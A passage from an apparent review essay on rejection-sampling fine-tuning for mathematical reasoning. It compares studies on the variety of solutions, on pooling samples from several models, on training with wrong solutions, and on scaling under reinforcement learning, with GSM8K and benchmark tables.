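Zhang and colleagues ran a larger experiment in which, as in RFT, one model wrote all the solutions. Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 answered problems in mathematics, science, logic-style synthetic tasks and instruction following, and about 246,000 of its solutions passed an answer checker. The researchers selected a diverse set and a set of similar examples from these solutions, each with 10,000, 25,000 or 50,000 examples. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on each set, then trained both resulting models with the same reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers over repeated attempts. On ten mathematics competitions, the model first fine-tuned on the diverse set scored 3.39 to 6.17 points higher on average pass@8.

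They measured how much solutions differ by comparing the structure of their reasoning. They used fixed rules to split each solution into steps and label each step by type, such as setup, computation, verification, exploration or backtracking. A list of 96 numbers, which they call a fingerprint, records how often each type occurs, which types follow one another and how the reasoning branches. For the diverse set, they grouped the fingerprints into clusters and repeatedly picked the solution farthest from those already chosen in its cluster. For the similar set, they took the solutions closest to the average fingerprint in each subject.

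The similar set is thus deliberately narrow, so the gap between the two sets overstates what a developer would gain over random selection. Zhang and colleagues compared their method with random selection in a separate experiment on three public datasets, and their method had a higher average score on all three. The method also selects from all problems in a subject, so the diverse and similar sets can cover different problems, and the benefit may not come from having several solutions to the same problem. Each result comes from one training run per condition.

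Their explanation for the benefit concerns reinforcement learning, which RFT does not include. The method they used compares a model's attempts at the same problem, so it learns nothing from a problem when all attempts succeed or all fail. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that G attempts give a mixed result is

1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ.

If a model's chance of solving a problem on each attempt rises from 1% to 10%, its chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts rises from about 8% to 57%. Making difficult problems occasionally solvable can therefore help later training a great deal while barely changing average accuracy. In a related test with OLMo3-7B, an open model, the version fine-tuned on diverse solutions gave both right and wrong answers to 35 of 64 problems before reinforcement learning, compared with 30 for the version fine-tuned on similar solutions.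 The diverse version's average accuracy was slightly lower at that point. This is evidence that variety prepares a model for further training, but it doesn't support Yuan and colleagues' claim that variety raises accuracy straight after fine-tuning.

Each of these studies also measures difference in its own way. In the babysitting question, 0.2 × 50 and 50 × 0.2 make two distinct paths under the equation rule. Under Ju and colleagues' measure they would be almost identical, because both solutions use the same method, and their fingerprints would be nearly the same, because both consist of two computations. A solution that tries an approach, abandons it and starts again could end with the same equations as a direct one. The two could then count as repeats under the equation rule, even though their fingerprints would differ considerably. A benefit from varied strategies or varied reasoning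 is therefore only indirect support for counting lists of equations.

### Rare methods and wrong answers

If variety matters, large samples may help because they contain solutions that a model seldom writes. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such solutions in training sets with one, two, four and eight samples per problem. They used a language model to label the methods in each solution, from modular arithmetic to proof by contradiction, and merged the labels into 138 methods. Larger sets covered more of the rare methods, and models trained on them used those methods more often on general reasoning tests. However, part of the increase in coverage comes from set size alone. A method counted as covered if it appeared at least 100 times, so a larger set would cover more methods even with the same mix of solutions.

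In a further experiment, Hou and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of rare methods by generating extra solutions and training a model only on those that used common methods. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, this model used rare methods in 40 correct answers, compared with 108 for a model trained on the ordinary mix. Training on rare methods evidently affects whether a model uses them. The counts do not show how many questions the model trained only on common methods solved with other methods instead.

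Hou and colleagues also varied the amount of data directly. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,400 mathematics problems and tested it on twelve general reasoning tasks. It averaged 38.7 when trained on one correct solution per problem, written by a version of the model already trained with reinforcement learning. Training on 39,623 correct solutions brought the average close to the reinforcement-learning model's 43.8, and adding 98,641 solutions with wrong final answers raised it to 43.7.

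Longer training does not explain the last gain, because three passes through the correct solutions took about as much computation as one pass through the full set but gave a lower score. Hou and colleagues suggest that wrong solutions still contain correct intermediate steps. This calls into question RFT's filter, which discards such solutions even when most of their steps are correct.

However, the wrong solutions also added some 7,000 problems to the training set, because only about 10,000 problems had a correct solution in the matched data. The additional problems may have helped, even with wrong solutions. But in an earlier comparison in the same study, leaving out the problems the model had failed to solve during reinforcement learning improved general reasoning, which is evidence against this explanation.

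The result may not carry over to GSM8K. The gain appeared on tasks outside mathematics, and Qwen2.5-7B already solved 88.6% of GSM8K before this training. Its solutions were also long enough that they could contain many useful steps before a mistake, while GSM8K solutions are short, so a wrong one contains much less correct reasoning.

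## Pooling samples from several models, and which models gain

In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan and colleagues also pooled samples from several models, because drawing more samples from one model yields fewer and fewer new reasoning paths. They expected different models to write different calculations.

### The pooled datasets

U13B merges the correct samples from four fine-tuned models: LLaMA-7B, LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA-13B and LLaMA2-13B. Each model answered every training question 100 times. U33B adds 100 samples per question from LLaMA-33B. If several models wrote the same list of equations, that list appears only once.

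U13B has 12.84 distinct paths per question and about 104,000 examples, including the human solutions. Before the merger, the four models had about 21 paths per question in total, so roughly 39% were duplicates across models. LLaMA-33B adds only 0.81 new paths per question, which brings U33B to 13.65 paths and about 110,000 examples. Each of the four smaller models is the only source of about 15% of the paths in U33B, and LLaMA-33B is the only source of 6.5%.

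Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned all seven base models on both sets. They did not sample from the two largest models, and they list this among the paper's limitations.

| Model | SFT | RFT on own samples | U13B | U33B | U13B gain over SFT | U33B gain over SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 35.9 | 41.7 | 49.3 | 49.1 | 13.4 | 13.2 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 41.6 | 47.5 | 50.3 | 51.2 | 8.7 | 9.6 |
| LLaMA-13B | 43.0 | 49.1 | 52.1 | 51.4 | 9.1 | 8.4 |
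| LLaMA2-13B | 50.0 | 54.8 | 55.4 | 55.3 | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| LLaMA-33B | 54.6 | 54.5 | 56.5 | 57.9 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| LLaMA-65B | 59.3 | – | 59.0 | 59.7 | −0.3 | 0.4 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 63.2 | – | 62.3 | 64.8 | −0.9 | 1.6 |

The gains of the four smaller models are well beyond sampling error. The two largest models lost 0.3 and 0.9 points with U13B, about 4 and 12 test questions, which is too few to distinguish from no change. Scores with the two pooled sets never differ by more than 2.5 points, which is also too little to show that either set is better.

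### Variety at test time

Models trained on pooled data also solve new questions in more ways. Yuan and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to every test question from the 7B and 13B models and counted the distinct lists of equations among the correct ones. The SFT models more often produced only one list for a question, and rarely more than eight. The models trained on U13B more often produced over ten lists.

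Part of this increase comes from higher accuracy, since a model with more correct samples has more chances to produce a new list. The majority voting results are better evidence that the variety is useful. Compared with RFT on a model's own samples, training on U13B raised the four smaller models' single-answer accuracy by 7.6, 2.8, 3.0 and 0.6 points, in the order of the table, and their accuracy with a vote over 100 answers by 9.1, 6.9, 6.3 and 3.7 points. LLaMA-33B did not share this benefit, with a voting score of 72.6% after SFT and 71.3% after training on U33B.

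### Whether weaker models gain more

Yuan and colleagues conclude that RFT helps weaker models more. This pattern is clear only when samples are pooled from several models. With self-generated samples, the four smaller models all gained about 5 or 6 points.

A weak model has more errors to correct, so comparing models by points gained can be misleading. The next table therefore gives the share of each model's SFT errors that further training removed.

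| Model | Own samples (%) | U13B (%) | U33B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 9.0 | 20.9 | 20.6 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 10.1 | 14.9 | 16.4 |
| LLaMA-13B | 10.7 | 16.0 | 14.7 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 9.6 | 10.8 | 10.6 |
| LLaMA-33B | −0.2 | 4.2 | 7.3 |
| LLaMA-65B | – | −0.7 | 1.0 |
| LLaMA2-70B | – | −2.4 | 4.3 |

The gains from pooled data still follow a gradient across the models when measured as the share of errors removed. With their own samples, the four smaller models each removed about a tenth of their errors, and LLaMA-33B was the only exception.

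A likely reason for the difference is that pooling lets weak models learn from stronger ones (distillation). For LLaMA-7B, three quarters of the samples behind U13B come from models that score 5.7 to 14.1 points higher after SFT. These models may also have solved training questions that LLaMA-7B never got right in 100 attempts. LLaMA2-13B is the strongest of the four, so the pool adds only samples from weaker models to its own. Its distinct paths per question rose from 5.29 to 12.84, but its accuracy with one answer rose by only 0.6 points. LLaMA2-13B should have gained more if the number of distinct paths were the key factor, as Yuan et al. argue.

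### Why LLaMA-33B did not improve on its own samples

LLaMA-33B solved 54.6% of the test questions after SFT and 54.5% after RFT on its own samples. On average, 88.7 of its 100 samples per training question were correct, but they contained only 2.78 distinct paths. That is about 32 correct solutions per distinct path, compared with about 10 for LLaMA-7B.

Yuan and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. They think the fine-tuned model had memorized the human solutions and mostly reproduced them. Their figures support this explanation. LLaMA-33B's sampling accuracy on training questions is 34 percentage points higher than its test accuracy, compared with 17 to 22 points for the four smaller models. All the models went through the training data three times with the same peak learning rate, which may have been too much for the larger ones.

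A higher sampling temperature partly restored the variety. At 1.0 instead of 0.7, LLaMA-33B wrote 82.4 correct solutions and 4.77 distinct paths per question, still slightly fewer paths than the smaller models. Yuan et al. expected that another setting would work better, but thought that searching for it would take too many resources. They do not report the accuracy of a model trained on the higher-temperature samples, so it is unknown whether the extra paths would have helped.

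A shortage of paths probably explains only part of LLaMA-33B's small gain. At 25 samples per question, the four smaller models had 2.88 to 2.94 distinct paths, hardly more than LLaMA-33B, but still gained 2.6 to 5.0 points over SFT. LLaMA-33B also gained only 1.9 points from the 12.84 paths in U13B. It may have had less to learn from additional solutions to the same grade-school problems.

### More models or more samples

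U13B differs from the single-model sets in the number of samples as well as the number of models. It draws on 400 samples per question, and Yuan et al. never sampled one model 400 times. Their results for smaller samples allow a rough estimate of what would have happened. Between 12 and 100 samples, each doubling multiplied LLaMA-7B's distinct paths by about 1.33. Two more doublings would give

5.25 × 1.33² ≈ 9.3

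paths per question, compared with 12.84 in U13B. If the trend continued, sampling LLaMA-7B alone would have supplied a little over half of the additional paths.

A similar estimate for accuracy leaves a larger gain that pooling might explain. Average accuracy over the four smaller models rose by 1.8 points in the last two doublings, from 25 to 100 samples. Another two doublings might add about the same, or less if returns diminish, while U13B added 3.5 points. LLaMA-7B's improvement accounts for more than half of that increase. Longer training is unlikely to be the reason, because LLaMA-7B scored only 43.6% after training on all of the roughly 400,000 examples, including repeats, nearly four times as many as U13B has. The gain beyond what more samples would explain could come from the variety of models or from the stronger ones among them, and the 2023 results are not enough to tell which.

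Drawing the U13B samples from several smaller models took about as much computation as sampling LLaMA-33B 100 times per question, but fine-tuning LLaMA-33B on them gave higher accuracy (56.5% against 54.5%). Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, compared sampling from smaller and larger models with the same computation. They could draw three times as many samples from Gemma2-9B, a Google model, as from the larger Gemma2-27B. On GSM8K, the smaller model's samples contained 134% to 158% more unique correct solutions per question. Faulty reasoning behind a correct answer was 2 percentage points more common in the smaller model's samples, based on a manual check of 50 solutions from each model. Training on the smaller model's samples gave equal or better results on GSM8K for all three models they fine-tuned, including Gemma2-27B itself.

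The smaller model's advantage came from the number of samples, because when Bansal and colleagues drew equally many from each model, the larger model's were better. They also divided the sampling budget between the two models on a harder set of competition problems. The mixture did worse than the unmixed data for two of the three models they trained and slightly better for the third. So mixing sources does not always help, at least when it means taking fewer samples from the smaller model.

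### Changing the source at a fixed number of solutions

Zhang and colleagues held the number of solutions constant and varied how many models, which they call teachers, wrote them. In one experiment, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on twelve solutions to each synthetic puzzle, either all from one teacher or from twelve. Both versions then went through the same reinforcement learning on another puzzle collection, Enigmata. Given 64 attempts at each of 125 test puzzles, the version with twelve teachers solved 35.2%, the version with one teacher solved 28.0%, and a version that skipped fine-tuning solved 12.8%.

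The effect also carried over to mathematics. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on puzzle solutions from one or twelve teachers, then used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. On the MATH-500 benchmark, average accuracy for a single attempt was 34.14% with one teacher and 65.08% with twelve, the largest difference in that comparison. With 64 attempts, the scores were about 81% and 83%, so the model with one teacher could solve nearly as many problems, but much less reliably.

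Adding teachers sometimes lowered accuracy. In another series of experiments, single-attempt accuracy, averaged over four mathematics benchmarks and two sets of training puzzles, was 30.36% with two teachers and 21.48% with five, though both beat one teacher. Each larger group kept the earlier teachers and added new ones, so the gain from a second teacher could have come from that teacher's quality rather than from variety. Zhang and colleagues also compared the twelve teachers with a single larger one, Qwen3-14B, and the twelve still did better. This makes it less likely that the usual single teacher was just a poor choice, but these are again single runs, scored after reinforcement learning.

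One of these experiments resembles the 2023 result, in which weaker models gained more. Zhang and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3 on mathematics solutions from either a group of models or Qwen3-4B alone, again with equal numbers of solutions. On 300 test problems with 64 attempts each, the group's solutions helped the smallest model most. The 4B model solved 33.3% after training on them and 21.7% after training on Qwen3-4B's solutions, while the 14B model gained only 1.3 points, or four problems. The group included models much larger than Qwen3-4B, so here too the weaker models may have benefited from stronger teachers.

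Hou and colleagues also varied the source of Qwen2.5-7B's training solutions, using one correct solution per problem. They combined solutions from the version of the model already trained with reinforcement learning and solutions from the stronger Qwen3-14B. Taking 70% from the reinforcement-trained version and 30% from Qwen3-14B gave the highest average on both mathematics and general reasoning.

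| Source of the solutions | Average on five mathematics benchmarks | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 42.7 | 88.6 |
| Related model only | 51.3 | 91.4 |
| 90% related, 10% stronger | 51.7 | 91.3 |
| 70% related, 30% stronger | 51.9 | 91.9 |
| 50% related, 50% stronger | 51.1 | 91.6 |
| 30% related, 70% stronger | 48.8 | 90.8 |
| 10% related, 90% stronger | 49.4 | 90.2 |
| Stronger model only | 50.3 | 90.5 |

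Hou and colleagues suggest that solutions from a related model suit the student better, and that a moderate share from other sources adds useful variety. In this experiment, training only on the stronger model's solutions helped less than training only on the related model's, which complicates the idea that weak models simply benefit from stronger teachers.

The evidence for mixing is weaker. In mathematics, the best mixture beat the related model's solutions by only 0.6 points. The best proportion also changed with the setting. With about 138,000 solutions, including wrong ones, the best share from the related model was 90%, but it was 50% in the same experiment on Qwen3-8B-Base. The 50% mixture averaged 42.6 on general reasoning, compared with 42.1 for the related model alone, a difference too small to make the exact ratio informative.

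### The cost of RFT and the case for better pre-training

RFT takes far less compute than pre-training. According to Yuan and colleagues, pre-training LLaMA-7B took 82,000 GPU hours. SFT took 0.6 GPU hours, sampling 100 solutions per question took about 10, and training on U33B took about 9, for a total of roughly 20. Including the fine-tuning and sampling of the other four models that contributed to U33B raises the total to nearly 400 GPU hours by the paper's figures, still less than half a percent of the pre-training time. This total excludes pre-training the other four models.

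Yuan et al. nevertheless call lower pre-training loss the fundamental solution. They reason that RFT takes so little compute that anyone can apply it to any base model, so the remaining differences between models come from the quality of the base model. They also expect RFT to run out of new reasoning paths, and believe that better pre-training would help with other tasks too. They imagine a model whose loss is as low as the randomness of its corpus allows, and suppose that it would score 100% with or without fine-tuning. This does not follow, because a model that predicted its corpus that well would also predict the mistakes in it.

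In Yuan et al.'s comparison of the two 7B models, additional pre-training took far more compute than RFT and raised accuracy less. LLaMA2-7B took 4.2 × 10²² more arithmetic operations to pre-train than LLaMA-7B and scored 2.1 points higher after both were trained on U33B. Building U33B and training LLaMA-7B on it took about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly two thousand times fewer, and raised accuracy by 13.2 points. However, RFT offers this gain only once, while pre-training can continue.

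Pooled data also made pre-training loss matter less. LLaMA2-7B was 5.7 points ahead of LLaMA-7B after SFT and 5.8 points ahead when each trained on its own samples, but only 1.0 point ahead with U13B. Yuan et al. infer that, with enough training data, model size, rather than loss, would predict accuracy. This inference fits poorly with their advice to lower the loss, and the 13B models only partly support it. The gap between the two 13B models shrank from 7.0 points to 3.3, which is still larger than the 1.8 points between LLaMA2-7B and the nearly twice as large LLaMA-13B.

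### Newer models and reinforcement learning

GSM8K now leaves little room to repeat these comparisons. Qwen2.5-7B got only about 150 test questions wrong before Hou and colleagues trained it, so it could not have gained 13.4 points, as LLaMA-7B did. The seven sources and mixtures in the table above produced scores from 90.2% to 91.9%, a difference of about 22 questions, which is too small to rank them.

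On harder problems, larger models seem to learn more efficiently, which looks like the opposite of what Yuan et al. found. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters by reinforcement learning on about 50,000 mathematics problems. They repeated each configuration three times and described the results with the equations

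log L = −k(N) · log X + E(N) and k(N) = K / (1 + N₀/N),

where L is the share of 500 held-out problems that the model gets wrong, N its number of parameters, and X the amount of computation or data used in training. E(N) sets the overall level of error for a model of that size. The learning efficiency k(N) determines how fast errors fall, since each doubling of X multiplies the error rate by 2 to the power −k(N). It rises with model size towards the limit K, reaching half of it at size N₀. The gains in efficiency became small beyond 32 billion parameters. Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters followed equations of the same form.

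Efficiency in this sense is the rate at which a model's errors shrink proportionally as training increases. A model whose error rate falls from 80% to 60% gains 20 points but removes only a quarter of its errors, while one whose error rate falls from 20% to 10% gains 10 points and removes half. If both used the same increase in training, the second would have the higher k. Yuan et al. instead compared models by their total gain over SFT from one fixed dataset.

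The choice of unit does not fully explain the contrast, because weaker models also removed a larger share of their errors with U13B. The source of the training data probably matters more. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, each model learned only from its own attempts, which the training procedure scored as right or wrong. With U13B, LLaMA-7B also learned from stronger models' solutions.
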